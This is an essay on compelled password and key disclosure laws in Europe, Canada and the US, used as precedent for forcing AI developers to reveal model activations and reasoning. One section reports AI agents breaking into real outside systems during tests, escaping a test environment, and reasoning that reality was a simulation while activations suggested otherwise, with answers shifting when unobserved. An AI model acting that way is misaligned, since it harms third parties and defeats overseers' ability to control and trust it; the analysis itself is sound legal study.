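# Compelled passwords as a precedent for forcing AI developers to reveal what is inside their models

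## Compelled passwords and the question they raise for AI models

A key disclosure law requires a person to give the authorities a password or encryption key, or to unlock data for them. Such laws exist because encryption can make the files on a phone unreadable even when police have the phone and a judge has approved the search. The authorities usually respond by seeking an order that the suspect produce the password, as Hochstrasser (2022) describes in *Encryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination*. Suspects object that this would make them help convict themselves.

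In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their systems had broken into other organisations' computers. These companies hold the records of what the systems did and can, to some extent, look inside the systems themselves. This raises the question of whether the password cases limit what a state can make such a company reveal.

The suspects' objection rests on two rights. The privilege against self-incrimination protects people facing a criminal charge from having to supply evidence against themselves. The closely related right to silence is the right to choose whether to speak to the authorities at all. In *Minteh v. France* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights tied the privilege to the will of the accused. The prosecution must prove its case without evidence that the state extracted by coercion or oppression in defiance of that will. The court added that the privilege also has the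 practical aim of avoiding miscarriages of justice.

The court first asks whether there was some compulsion and whether the person compelled faces or expects a criminal charge. If so, it asks whether the material exists independently of the will, meaning that it is there whatever the suspect decides, as a blood sample is. The privilege does not cover such material. For other material, the court still weighs how severe the compulsion was, what safeguards applied and how the prosecution used the result, so even protected material can end up in evidence.

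### The device, the code and the contents

A locked phone combines a device, a code and the contents. Police can seize the device like other physical evidence. The code is usually something a person has memorized. The contents are messages, photographs and other data, most of which were on the phone before the police arrived. Courts disagree about compelled passwords largely because they differ on which of the three an order targets.

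French police stopped Lamin Minteh in November 2017 for driving without a seatbelt. They found €6,680 in cash with traces of cocaine and cannabis, a block of cannabis resin and, after searching his home, four mobile phones in all. When they asked for the codes, he said he wished to remain silent. The officer warned him that refusing was a further offence, for which French law allows three years in prison and a fine of €270,000. The police never got into the phones, but the French courts convicted him of both the drug offences and the refusal. He complained to the European court about the conviction for refusing.

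The judges ruled against him unanimously. They accepted that the threat of prosecution was compulsion and that he faced a criminal charge. But they held that the police wanted the code only to reach the data, and that the data existed independently of his will, because the phones were already in police hands and forensic specialists could have got in without him.

The legal scholar Javier Escobar Veas finds this unconvincing. In Verfassungsblog's *Compelled Decryption of a Mobile Phone* (2026), he distinguishes the data the police ultimately wanted from the passcode they demanded, which existed only in Minteh's memory. Giving up a code also proves that the person knows it and probably controls the phone. Fair Trials, a campaign group that intervened in the case, had likewise argued that a memorised passcode should be protected. Escobar Veas also objects that nobody established that forensic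 tools could have opened these phones, and that if the privilege depends on such tools, it shrinks each time they improve. He asks whether the privilege would disappear once a state could read a suspect's thoughts. That is still speculative for humans, but developers already have crude tools for doing something similar with AI models.

Ireland's Supreme Court examined the passcode itself more closely and reached a similar result. In *Poptoshev v DPP* (2025), as Irish Legal News reported in *Supreme Court*, a man refused to give the passwords for two smartphones and a computer that police had seized in a fraud investigation. The court held that stating a passcode does engage the privilege, since it can be evidence that the suspect possessed and used the device. But it upheld the law on the condition that the prosecution may not use the compelled password against the suspect. The prosecution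 may still use the device's contents, because they already existed. Lawyers call the protection for the password "use immunity", which means that what a person is compelled to say or do can't be used as evidence against them.

To rely on the Fifth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that contains the privilege, a suspect must show that unlocking is compelled, incriminating and "testimonial", according to NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers. An act is testimonial if it communicates something the person knows or believes. Fakhoury (2012), in *A combination or a key?*, recalls the Supreme Court's distinction between a physical key, which the state may demand, and a combination held only in the mind, which it may not. The law professor Orin Kerr takes a narrower view in an essay whose abstract the blogger Dissent posted in 2018. He argues that typing in a password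 implies only the statement "I know the password", so the privilege should fail wherever the government can prove by other means that the suspect knows it.

Countries differ on whether a suspect can be forced to reveal a password. France punishes anyone who knows the key and withholds it, including suspects. The United Kingdom can imprison a person for two years for refusing, or five in cases of national security or child indecency, and India's maximum is seven years. Hong Kong made refusal a crime under its national security rules on March 23, 2026, which prompted Afonin's (2026) survey of such laws, *The Geography of Coercion*. Finland lets investigators demand passwords from a system's owner or administrator but exempts the suspect, German law offers no basis for making a suspect surrender a key, and Canadian courts have refused to make an accused person unlock a phone. The United States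 has no general key disclosure statute, and its courts have disagreed. In January 2012 a federal judge in Colorado ordered a woman to decrypt her laptop; a month later, in another case, a federal appeals court held that forcing a person to do so violated the Fifth Amendment. Since 2020 Belgium's highest courts have let investigators demand the access code from a suspect, although article 88quater of its code of criminal procedure still bars them from making the suspect operate the device. Popular summaries that still list Belgium among the countries that shield suspects, such as ElcomSoft's *Digital Rights vs. State Power*, are out of date.

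Most of this argument concerns suspects, but an order to help an investigation can also go to a third party, meaning anyone who is not its suspect. A phone company that opens a customer's account faces no charge of its own, so it ordinarily has no privilege to invoke, and it cannot invoke the customer's. It may have other objections, such as cost, confidentiality or the reach of the court's powers. The recipient of an order can therefore matter more than its wording, because a demand that a suspect could resist may be routine when it goes to the company that stores the same data. A company that starts as a helpful witness may also come under suspicion itself, and the material it has already handed over could then become evidence against it.

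### A break-in by an AI agent

The AI models discussed here are programs that produce text. An agent is a model with tools that let it act, for instance by running commands on a computer. The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the company or person that runs it for a purpose, and may be separate from the developer.

A model's weights are the stored numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it behaves. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Before it answers or acts, a model often also writes out reasoning in ordinary language, which the user may never see. Here, "hidden states" means what goes on inside a model out of its user's sight, mainly activations and undisclosed written reasoning.

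In a hypothetical case, a customer hires an AI agent from an operator, which runs it on a developer's model. While carrying out the customer's task, the agent breaks into another company's server. The police want the customer's chats with the agent and the model's saved written reasoning. They also want someone to read the model's activations to learn whether it registered that the server was real and not part of an exercise. "Registered" here means that the activations carried that information, and leaves open whether a model knows things as a person does.

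The first two requests are for fairly ordinary records. AI platforms often store chat logs, which, according to Tech Policy Press, can be subject to subpoena, seizure under a warrant or disclosure in a lawsuit. The request for activations is more unusual. Activations no longer exist unless somebody has saved them, and even a saved set is a mass of numbers that means nothing until a specialist interprets it. Activations do not obviously resemble the device, the code or the contents.

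The customer and the police are the only important fictional parts of this scenario. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was installed on 15 outside systems. It then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security vendor's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

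Anthropic at first largely accepted that reasoning as written, and later said that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed. It therefore examined the model's activations with a tool that turns them into short English descriptions. For 44 of the 234 actions whose written reasoning referred to a simulated environment, the tool's output contained a signal that the environment was real. The police in the invented case want this kind of reading, but it is weak evidence because the tool can make things up. Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive on its own.

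Compulsion could fall on four different targets:

1. The customer, who may well be a suspect. The customer can invoke the privilege against questions and, in some countries, against a demand for a password, but the chats sit on somebody else's servers.
2. The company as a third party. The developer or the operator holds evidence about an offence of which the police do not suspect it.
3. The company or its staff as suspects. Florida's attorney general, for example, has opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over messages between its chatbot and the suspect in a university shooting, as CyberMaterial reports.
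4. The model. Investigators could put questions to it or have its activations read, whether or not it has any standing to object.

Questioning a model is already practical. Anthropic replayed the saved record of the Mythos 5 incident up to a chosen point, inserted a question and collected the answers. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers under ordinary conditions and in 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. Police face a similar difficulty when they question suspects, whose answers can also depend on who will hear them.

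It is uncertain whether the answer would help to convict anybody. The main American hacking statute covers acts done "knowingly" or "intentionally", and Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that an agent's intention would be hard to attribute to the company behind it. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) also quotes a former prosecutor, Michael Zweiback, who thinks the department could act against a company that tested its agents recklessly. On that theory, the model's hidden states would matter mainly for what they suggest about the company, such as whether it had warnings in its own files.

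### Whether any court has ruled

As of early December 2026, no court is known to have decided whether the privilege against self-incrimination limits an order to reveal a model's hidden states, or to have applied the password cases to such an order. The authorities' demands have so far taken more familiar forms.

The closest real dispute began in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 3 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of 14 other states told OpenAI to preserve the evidence. Their list includes all materials on the unreleased model involved and any notes an agent had left for future versions of itself. It does not mention activations, but the parties could dispute whether "all materials" covers them. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena later that month. When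 Tucker wrote in late September, the FBI had announced no investigation. California sued in November, alleging that agents had escaped control more than 80 times, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Courts have more experience with private litigants who want to see inside software. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, find that developers resist by citing trade secrets, users' privacy and the burden of producing the material. They also examined 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and found that judges declined to compel disclosure in 21. These cases are an imperfect guide, because a defendant asking for a vendor's code has much less power than a state with a warrant. Still,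 they suggest that a developer's lawyers would begin with trade secrets, privacy and burden rather than self-incrimination. Cen and colleagues add that a developer outside the lawsuit has stronger protection against compelled access than one that is a party to it, so a third party may be hard to compel even if it lacks the privilege against self-incrimination.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, invoked the Fifth Amendment against a California law that requires summaries of training data. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that xAI objected to the law for exposing trade secrets. That argument rests on the amendment's protection of property, not its privilege against self-incrimination, and PPC Land reports that the court found it too abstract to justify blocking the law. The privilege came up for an individual, when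 xAI accused an engineer, Xuechen Li, of stealing its code. Li's lawyer worried that parts of a restraining order could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

Whether a model could claim the privilege itself is still only a matter of speculation. The forum post *Legal Personhood—The Fifth Amendment (Part 2)* proposes a test under which a "digital mind" could hold the privilege if it could understand and carry out the duty to testify, and could suffer the penalties for refusing. The post predicts that if the first cases are about constitutional rights, American courts will start by denying that such a mind is a person.

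## Canada's refusal to make an accused person unlock a phone

Canada had no law written specifically to make an accused person give up a password when the law professor Robert Diab discussed the leading case in Global News' *Can Canadian courts force you to reveal your password?*. The Crown (the prosecution) has relied instead on section 487.02 of the Criminal Code. It allows a judge who issues a warrant to make an assistance order, which requires "a person" to help carry out the warrant if the help may reasonably be considered necessary. The section does not exempt the accused, so any protection has to come from the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that guarantees individual rights.

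### The early cases

Lawyers have understood since at least 2010, when Quebec's Court of Appeal decided *R v Boudreau-Fontaine*, that a search warrant cannot order a suspect to disclose the passwords to electronic devices, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's post *The Right to Silence Carries the Right to Keep Passwords Secret* (2023). But an appeal court's rulings bind only the courts of its own province, and the Crown kept asking for such orders in Ontario.

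In *R v Talbot* (2017), the Crown applied for an assistance order that would make Talbot supply the passcode to a cellphone, as Law360 Canada's *CANADIAN CHARTER OF RIGHTS AND FREEDOMS* (2018) describes. Police had arrested him for second-degree murder and found the phone on him. They had a warrant to examine it, but a swipe pattern locked the screen and they had failed to get around it. The only other method might not have worked and could have destroyed the data.

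Talbot's lawyers objected that the order would make him an instrument of the state, gathering evidence to strengthen the case against himself. They added that the swipe pattern was a product of his thoughts and gave access to intimate details of his life. A warrant largely addresses the privacy concern, because a judge has already decided that the police may look. It does not address the objection that the state is using the accused against himself, which was the deciding issue in the next case.

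### The Crown's two arguments in Shergill

In *R v Shergill* (2019), the accused faced several charges of sexual offences and child pornography, and the alleged victim was a 15-year-old girl. The police seized his BlackBerry when they arrested him, but they could not open it without risking destroying its contents. The Crown asked Justice Philip Downes of the Ontario Court of Justice for a warrant to search the phone and an assistance order to make Shergill unlock it. Judges usually hear such requests from the Crown alone, but Shergill's lawyers were able to oppose this one, as CAN-TECH Law's *Forced Unlocking Amounts to Self-Incrimination* (2019) recounts.

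The Crown said the order was a practical matter that raised no Charter concerns. It argued that unlocking a phone gives access to evidence without creating any. The Charter already lets the state take fingerprints, breath and DNA from an accused person. Like that evidence, the files on the BlackBerry existed before anyone compelled Shergill to do anything, and a judge could authorise the police to see them.

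The Crown accepted that handing over a password, unlike giving fingerprints, is a form of testimony. It therefore offered use immunity, so that the prosecution could not use Shergill's knowledge of the password against him. If the Crown's arguments were right, he would lose nothing he was entitled to keep, because he had no right to withhold the files from a lawful search, and the one new fact he supplied, that he could open the phone, would stay out of the trial.

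Downes rejected both arguments. The Crown had stressed that the password had no value as evidence, and that the police did not need to learn it as long as Shergill unlocked the phone. Downes reasoned that the police needed Shergill's communication to reach the evidence they were "really after", so making him communicate would incriminate him even if the password itself had no value as evidence. He relied on an earlier Supreme Court decision, *R v White*, which held that the protection does not vary with the importance of the information a person has to give.

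He also doubted that the files existed independently of the compulsion in any useful sense. The police would never obtain them without the order, and he found it "somewhat artificial" to treat them as evidence that was already there. The European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view in Minteh's case, partly because it believed that specialists could have opened his phones without him, whereas the police in *Shergill* had no safe way to open the phone themselves.

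The weakest part of the ruling is the idea that unlocking the phone would create new evidence. The messages and pictures were on the BlackBerry whether or not the police could read them. If evidence counted as new whenever the police needed the accused's help to get it, a breath sample would count too, since a driver has to blow into the device, but Canadian law allows the police to demand one. The right to silence is a stronger basis for the refusal. Downes called it "the more significant principle", according to the extracts in privacylawyer.ca's *Ontario court refuses to order accused to unlock his smartphone* (2019).

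The Crown's offer of immunity failed because it covered only the fact that Shergill knew the password. The Crown could still have shown the court every picture on the phone, and prosecutors can usually prove in other ways that a phone belongs to the accused. In Downes's view, "nothing short of full derivative use immunity" could have repaired the harm. Derivative use immunity also covers evidence found by means of the forced statement, which here meant the contents of the phone. Such immunity would have made the order useless for prosecuting Shergill, so the Crown had little reason to want it. Ireland's Supreme Court, by contrast, later accepted immunity for the password alone.

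Downes still issued the warrant. A warrant permits the police to search and requires only that the accused not interfere. The police could keep the BlackBerry and try to break into it by any lawful technical means, though they risked wiping it. The ruling therefore protected Shergill from having to help unlock the phone, but it did not protect the phone's contents from a lawful search.

### Why the ruling rests on section 7

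The Charter's most explicit protection against self-incrimination is section 11(c), which gives a person charged with an offence the right not to be compelled to be a witness in proceedings against them for that offence. Shergill was facing charges, but the decision did not rest on section 11(c), because that section applies to formal proceedings and the Crown wanted his help during the investigation. At trial, the Crown planned to rely on the files and not on anything he had said.

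Section 7 also applies before trial. It protects everyone's life, liberty and security of the person, and allows the state to take these away only in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice". The section doesn't mention silence or self-incrimination, but the Supreme Court has read protections for both into it, because the rights that apply at trial would offer little protection if the police could get the same statement beforehand. In *R v Hebert*, Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that a detained person must have a free choice about whether to speak to the authorities. Downes based his decision on that passage. Because the accused faced prison, an order to unlock his phone would have put his liberty at stake, and it would have taken away that choice.

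Section 11(c) is also firmer than section 7. It sets a flat rule for a narrow setting, while section 7 has a court decide what fundamental justice requires in the circumstances and weigh the individual's interests against the state's. In weighing them, Downes accepted that encryption causes real difficulties for the police and that the public has a compelling interest in prosecuting crimes like those alleged. He still found the breach too fundamental to allow, because the order would have made Shergill provide information that existed only in his mind and that could prove crucial to convicting him.

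A rule that depends on weighing interests can change when the interests change, or when Parliament designs a power with better safeguards. Downes allowed that a different approach might be warranted, through legislation or through changes to the precedents that bound him. A new statute would still have to satisfy section 7, but a court would be judging a scheme that Parliament had designed for passwords rather than a general power to order assistance.

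### How far other courts support it

*Shergill* is a trial-level decision, so other judges may find it persuasive but do not have to follow it. Diab and Putnam (2019), in *Is Password Compulsion Constitutional in Canada?*, call it the first Canadian case to deal directly with whether compelling a password is constitutional. Being first makes the decision important, but it also means there was little precedent to support it, although Talbot's lawyers had raised the same objection two years earlier.

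The strongest support since then comes from Ontario's Court of Appeal in *R v O'Brien* (2023). On February 28, 2019, three police officers woke John O'Brien and his wife to carry out a warrant to search their home and seize electronic devices. According to *Police Conduct During Searches and Seizures Under the Canadian Charter*, an account of the case by the law firm AHBL, the officers demanded the couple's passwords almost as soon as they entered. They did not tell O'Brien that he could refuse. He complied, and the police found incriminating material on his smartphone and a Dell computer.

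Evidence at the trial showed that officers routinely asked for passwords during such searches without explaining that nobody had to answer. The trial judge found that they had violated O'Brien's right to silence, among other rights, and excluded what they had found on the phone. She admitted the contents of the computer because she accepted police testimony that its password was also written on paper in front of the machine, so his answer had made no difference.

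The appeal judges disagreed. They held that the possibility of getting into the Dell computer without O'Brien's help could affect how much the breach had harmed him, but did not make the officers' conduct less serious. They regarded that conduct as deliberate and systemic. They also held, in a passage McCarthy Tétrault quotes, that officers who asked for the password "were seeking self-incriminating information from him". They excluded the computer evidence, set aside the conviction and ordered a new trial. In Minteh's case, by contrast, a similar possibility of access had counted against the accused.

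In *O'Brien*, a higher court accepted that a password can be self-incriminating because of what it opens, even if the password itself proves nothing. This supports *Shergill* on its most disputed point. But *O'Brien* did not involve an assistance order. The officers had asked for the passwords while relying on a warrant that did not entitle them to an answer, and the appeal concerned whether the evidence they obtained should be admitted. The decision leaves open what a court would do if Parliament expressly gave judges the power to compel passwords.

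The Ontario Court of Appeal was more cautious a year later in *R. v. Scott* (2024), a case about border searches. Jeremy Pike and David Scott had separately returned to Canada in 2020, Pike with 14 digital devices and Scott with 13. Border officers demanded their passwords, searched the devices and found child sexual abuse material. The law at the time let officers search devices without any objective grounds for suspicion. The court declared that power unconstitutional but suspended the declaration for six months to give Parliament time to replace the law.

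The judges also held that demanding a password at the border amounts to a detention, because a reasonable traveller would expect an intrusive search and could not lawfully refuse or walk away. Once the officers demanded the passwords, they had to tell the men without delay that they could speak to a lawyer, but they waited 84 minutes in Pike's case and 55 in Scott's.

But the judges declined to decide whether the demand also violated the protection against self-incrimination in section 7, because Scott had not raised the point at trial and neither man challenged the trial judge's ruling on it on appeal. The judges also let the prosecution use the evidence, unlike in *O'Brien*. When deciding whether to exclude evidence after a Charter breach, Canadian courts consider how serious the state's conduct was, how badly the breach affected the accused and how much society would gain from a trial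 on all the evidence. The border officers had relied in good faith on the law as courts then understood it, whereas the officers who searched O'Brien's home had known that people expect their passwords to be private and had asked anyway.

A suspect in Ontario can therefore expect a court to refuse to make them unlock a phone, but can be less confident that it will exclude the contents from evidence if police obtain the password improperly.

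### The case for compelling passwords

The legal scholars Steven Penney and Dylan Gibbs have made the fullest argument that Canada could compel people to give up their passwords without breaching the Charter. They start from the premise that encryption has no real equivalent among older ways of hiding things, since no safe could keep the police out permanently. They reject making technology companies build in a way for the police to read encrypted data, because criminals and foreign spies could exploit the same weakness. An order to the individual user creates no such weakness, and they think it could be designed to respect the user's rights.

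Their argument depends on separating the password from the fact of knowing it. In their view, a password works like a physical key, even though it is written in letters and numbers, because it conveys nothing about the world or its owner's experience. A person who unlocks a phone communicates only "I am able to decrypt the data". That statement can be incriminating, so they would keep it out of the trial. They would not exclude the files, because the owner created them without any pressure from the state.

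Penney and Gibbs find a parallel in the law on drunk driving. The police can make a driver perform physical sobriety tests at the roadside. In *R v Orbanski*, the Supreme Court suggested that prosecutors probably could not use the driver's performance to prove impairment, but that the police could rely on it to demand a breath sample, and could then use the sample as evidence. Penney and Gibbs want to treat unlocking the same way, as a compelled act that can lead the police to evidence without becoming evidence itself.

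Penney and Gibbs also consider the dangers that the protection against self-incrimination exists to prevent. One is false confession, but a wrong password fails to open the phone and can't help convict an innocent person. Another is abuse by investigators, who might press a suspect for more than the law requires, but here the demand ends once the phone is open. Penney and Gibbs suggest that a legal duty to unlock might even reduce investigators' temptation to use improper pressure in interviews.

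Their proposed law would have two main safeguards:

- Except in emergencies, the police would need a judge's approval in advance. They would have to show reasonable and probable grounds to believe that the person can decrypt the data, and that they are lawfully entitled to it.
- The prosecution could use the decrypted files, but not the fact that the accused had decrypted them under compulsion.

Requiring prior approval is meant to stop the police from demanding passwords from a whole group of people to find out which of them controlled a device. Without it, people who could not comply would fear punishment. Penney and Gibbs see this as a matter of privacy, so they address it under section 8 of the Charter, which protects against unreasonable searches.

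Penney and Gibbs's second safeguard is close to what the Crown offered Shergill, which Downes considered inadequate. Penney and Gibbs argue that compelling a suspect to unlock a phone produces only proof that he can open it, so excluding that proof puts him back where he would have been without encryption. In Downes's view, the compulsion also produces the whole case that the police can build once the phone is open.

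Penney and Gibbs have the better account of where the files came from. They are less convincing about the password. The police can find a physical key without its owner's help, but a memorised password requires the owner to communicate, and that difference matters for the right to silence. Whether a confession is reliable does not settle whether the state may force someone to speak. The free choice that McLachlin described would be weak if it applied only to people whose answers might be false.

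Diab and Putnam criticise both positions and recommend reforming the Criminal Code. Diab, writing in Global News, suggests that judges might weigh the severity of the breach against the seriousness of the offence in each case, much as they do when deciding whether to admit improperly obtained evidence. Neither side would then always win, but the right would be harder to use, since suspects would not know whether they could refuse until a judge had ruled. He also notes that scholars disagree about how badly the police need these powers. Some think the police have so much other data that compelled decryption is only a convenience, while others point to murders and sexual assaults for which nothing can replace what is on the phone.

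### The customer's choice whether to speak

Downes reasoned that the right to silence protects a human being's choice about whether to help the authorities build a case. In the invented case, the police suspect a customer whose AI agent broke into another company's server. Suppose this happens in Ontario, and the police arrest the customer and obtain a warrant for the customer's laptop. A judge who followed *Shergill* would refuse to order the customer to state the laptop's password. An order to type it in privately should also fail, since Downes was not persuaded by the suggestion that the police need never learn the password. The same reasoning covers the password to the customer's account with the operator. The police could ask what the customer had told the agent to do, but the customer could refuse to answer.

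The chats are much less protected. The customer wrote them before the police were involved, and the operator has its own copy. If the police obtain that copy, they have not asked the customer to say or do anything, so the choice that section 7 protects does not arise. The customer also cannot rely on Downes's point that the evidence would never have reached the police without the accused. Someone who had used the agent to think through private plans might reply that reading the chats is uncomfortably close to reading a mind. Canadian law, as Penney and Gibbs describe it, treats existing documents mainly as a matter of privacy, so the customer would do better to challenge the search under section 8. The operator would have to make its own objections to helping, and McCarthy Tétrault cautions that other considerations may apply when a warrant requires an organisation's IT department to assist.

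The customer has an even weaker claim over the model's written reasoning and activations. The customer did not produce them, may never have seen them and could not reveal them by agreeing to talk. They might still be damaging, for instance if the written reasoning repeats an instruction to break into the server. But the right to silence covers only what the customer can be made to contribute, so it gives the customer no say over what the police learn from somebody else's computers.

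## Belgium's line between giving a code and operating a device

Canadian courts had to derive an accused person's protection from a few broad words in the Charter, but Belgium has had a specific law since 2000, article 88quater of its code of criminal procedure. The law distinguishes between telling investigators how to get into a computer and operating it for them. Investigators can demand only the first from a suspect, who may therefore have to disclose a phone's passcode but cannot be required to enter it. In *Shergill*, the Crown argued almost the reverse, that the accused lost nothing by unlocking his phone as long as he told nobody the password.

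### The two duties

When the Belgian government proposed the law, it was worried that the police often lacked the expertise to search a computer system and had few ways to make outsiders help. The Belgian Constitutional Court's *Arrêt n° 28/2020* (2020) contains both the government's explanation and the text of the article.

Paragraph 1 creates the information duty. An investigating judge, who leads a criminal investigation, can impose it on anyone the judge presumes to have special knowledge of the system under search or of the services that protect or encrypt its data. A police officer acting for the judge can do the same. The person must explain how the system works and how to get into it, or how to reach the data in an understandable form. The judge must give reasons specific to the case. The paragraph does not mention suspects.

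Paragraph 2 creates the cooperation duty. The judge can order "any appropriate person" to operate the system, or to find, copy, make accessible, block or remove the relevant data. People have to comply only as far as they are able. The government described this as an exceptional measure, for example when a system is too complex for the officers on the spot.

The judge cannot impose the cooperation duty on the suspect or on the people listed in article 156 of the code. These are the suspect's parents, children and other close relatives, as Catherine Forget, a Brussels lawyer, explains in her note on a ruling of the Cour de cassation (2020). The exemption covers only this duty, so a mother can refuse to search her son's laptop for the police, but article 156 gives her no right to withhold the password if she knows it.

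Paragraph 3 sets the penalties. In the version that applied to the 2020 cases, refusing to perform either duty or obstructing the search carried six months to three years in prison, a fine of €26 to €20,000, or both. If the help could have prevented an offence or limited its effects, the penalty rose to one to five years in prison, with a fine of €500 to €50,000.

Those figures may be out of date. Belgium's new Penal Code was due to take effect on September 1, 2026, according to *Les infractions contre l'administration de la justice dans le nouveau Code pénal* (Gustin, 2026). The new code brings together many offences of obstructing an investigation, though Gustin counts the digital side of investigations among its gaps. In February 2026 the lower house of parliament adopted a bill to fit the code of criminal procedure to the new system, which grades offences by numbered levels of punishment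 (Chambre des représentants de Belgique, *Articles adoptés par la séance plénière*, 2026).

### The Court of Cassation on the access code

Because paragraph 1 does not mention suspects, Belgian judges disagreed about whether it applied to them. In May 2019 one chamber of the Ghent court of appeal held that making a suspect give a code violated the right to silence. Another chamber held in June that it did not, as Forget records.

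The Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest criminal court, settled the question on February 4, 2020. Police investigating a man for drug offences had found two mobile phones on him, and he had refused an investigating judge's order to give the codes. The Ghent court of appeal acquitted him of the refusal. The Court of Cassation overturned the acquittal and sent the case to the Antwerp court of appeal.

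An English version of the ruling, the Court of Cassation's *Case Translation* (2020), contains two conditions for punishing a suspect who withholds a code:

- When the investigators ask for the code, they must already have found the device without coercing the suspect.
- The prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the suspect knows the code.

The condition about the device prevents investigators from using the information duty to make someone reveal where a phone is hidden. The French translation has "examined" where the English one has "detected", but both later describe the device as already discovered. The condition about knowledge protects people who have forgotten their codes. A judge can issue the order on a presumption, but a court needs proof to convict. The judges also noted that nobody had disputed that the request was proportionate to the investigation.

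The court's main reason was that an access code exists independently of the will of the person who knows it. The code stays the same whether or not the person discloses it, and investigators can check it at once by trying it, so the judges saw no risk of unreliable evidence. They also called the code "neutral" because it is distinct from any incriminating data on the phone. The suspect can still contest whatever the police find there. The judges considered the order necessary because encryption is widely available and can make a phone very difficult or even impossible to open.

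The argument about reliability is sound but limited. A frightened suspect can confess to something he did not do, but a false code will not open a phone. The court also held that the main purpose of the privilege is to exclude false statements made under duress. The European Court of Human Rights instead puts respect for the accused's will first, and on that view it is not enough to show that the compelled answer will be true.

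Forget also objects to several other steps. She doubts that a phone's code exists independently of its owner's will, because the owner normally chooses the code and can change it, sometimes remotely. An English court had answered a similar point in 2008, in *R v S and A*. The judges reasoned that even if a suspect created the key, it is independent of the suspect's will from then on, at least until somebody changes it. That answer works for the digits themselves, but the suspect still has to decide to say them.

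Forget also points out that a neutral code can incriminate indirectly, through what it unlocks. She is baffled by the court's claim that it had to balance the privilege against the right to liberty and security. That right limits when the state can detain people, and she considers it a "dangerous" slip to use it to justify an investigative power over suspects.

An EU directive on the presumption of innocence, which the judges quoted at length, supports both sides. Its article 7 lets authorities gather evidence that exists independently of the suspect's will, but its preamble says that they should not compel suspects to provide information against their wishes. The preamble's examples of permitted evidence include documents that the law requires people to keep and produce, but as Forget notes, no law requires anyone to keep a password. The judges concluded that nothing in the directive prevented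 them from punishing the suspect, but they did not explain how they reconciled these passages.

### Why operating the device is different

Sixteen days later the Constitutional Court ruled on a different defendant's case. The Antwerp court of appeal had asked it why the state could punish a suspect for refusing to comply with the information duty when it could not impose the cooperation duty on him. It seems odd that the privilege rules out one kind of forced help but allows the other.

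The government replied that giving access to a computer is like letting the police into a house they have a right to search. The suspect must let them in but need not show them where the evidence is. The Cour constitutionnelle accepted that the two duties differ in kind. The information duty requires the suspect to supply information that gives access to a particular system, and the privilege against self-incrimination does not apply as long as that information exists independently of the suspect's will. The cooperation duty would require the suspect to take an active part in gathering evidence, which could lead to self-incrimination. The court therefore upheld the difference in treatment.

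This distinction is easiest to defend when investigators want a suspect to search the files. A suspect who picks out three relevant messages from ten thousand uses his own knowledge of what he did and shows the police which messages matter. The government had this in mind when it told parliament that an accused person could not be made to look for data. The distinction is much weaker for unlocking a phone. Whether the suspect enters the code or tells it to an officer who enters it, he contributes the same knowledge and the police see the same files.

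The information duty also covers explaining how a system works. The Constitutional Court's condition that the information must exist independently of the suspect's will could matter here, because a code is fixed before anyone asks for it, while a suspect has to compose an explanation on the spot and may leave things out or get them wrong. The Court of Cassation's reasons fit such an explanation badly, because it can change and the police may have no quick way to check it. Neither court had to decide whether a suspect who built a complicated system must explain it.

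Suppose the customer whose AI agent broke into another company's server lives in Antwerp. An investigating judge could order the customer to state the password for a laptop the police had already found. If the judge had extended the search to the customer's account with the operator, the order could probably cover the account's password too. But the judge could not make the customer log in and find the conversation in which the agent received its task.

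The Constitutional Court dealt with privacy in a single paragraph, reasoning that the authorities need adequate means to prosecute crime. But Forget objects that article 88quater applies to minor offences as well as serious ones, and does not require the judge to try less intrusive methods first. A later EU ruling strengthens her objection. In October 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that national law may let police access a phone's data if the law defines the relevant offences precisely enough and respects proportionality. Except in urgent cases, a judge or independent authority must also approve the access in advance. An order from an investigating judge should satisfy the prior approval requirement, but article 88quater lists no offences.

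### From Saunders to Minteh

Both Belgian courts took their test, whether material exists independently of the suspect's will, from *Saunders v United Kingdom*, a 1996 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, had been obliged to answer government inspectors' questions about a takeover, and prosecutors used his answers at his trial. The European Court found that this violated his right to a fair trial. But it made an exception for material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant, samples of breath, blood and urine, and tissue for DNA tests.

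One of the judges, Martens, disagreed with this distinction. He asked whether the air that a suspected drunk driver has to blow into a breathalyser exists independently of the driver's will, and then asked the same about a PIN code or an encryption key in a suspect's memory. The court did not deal directly with compelled decryption until thirty years later.

The court's cases on documents were also hard to reconcile with the test. In *Funke v France* (1993), a man was convicted for refusing to give customs officers documents that might have incriminated him. In *J.B. v Switzerland* (2001), the tax authorities fined a man for refusing to hand over papers about his investments. The court found violations of the privilege in both cases, even though documents exist regardless of what their owner wants.

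In *Minteh v France*, decided on May 19, 2026, the European Court of Human Rights applied the test to the data on the phones, not the code. It relied on the fact that the authorities had seized the phones and might be able to access them forensically. In its view, the seizure distinguished the case from *Funke* and *J.B.*, in which the authorities lacked the information and could get it only by compelling the person.

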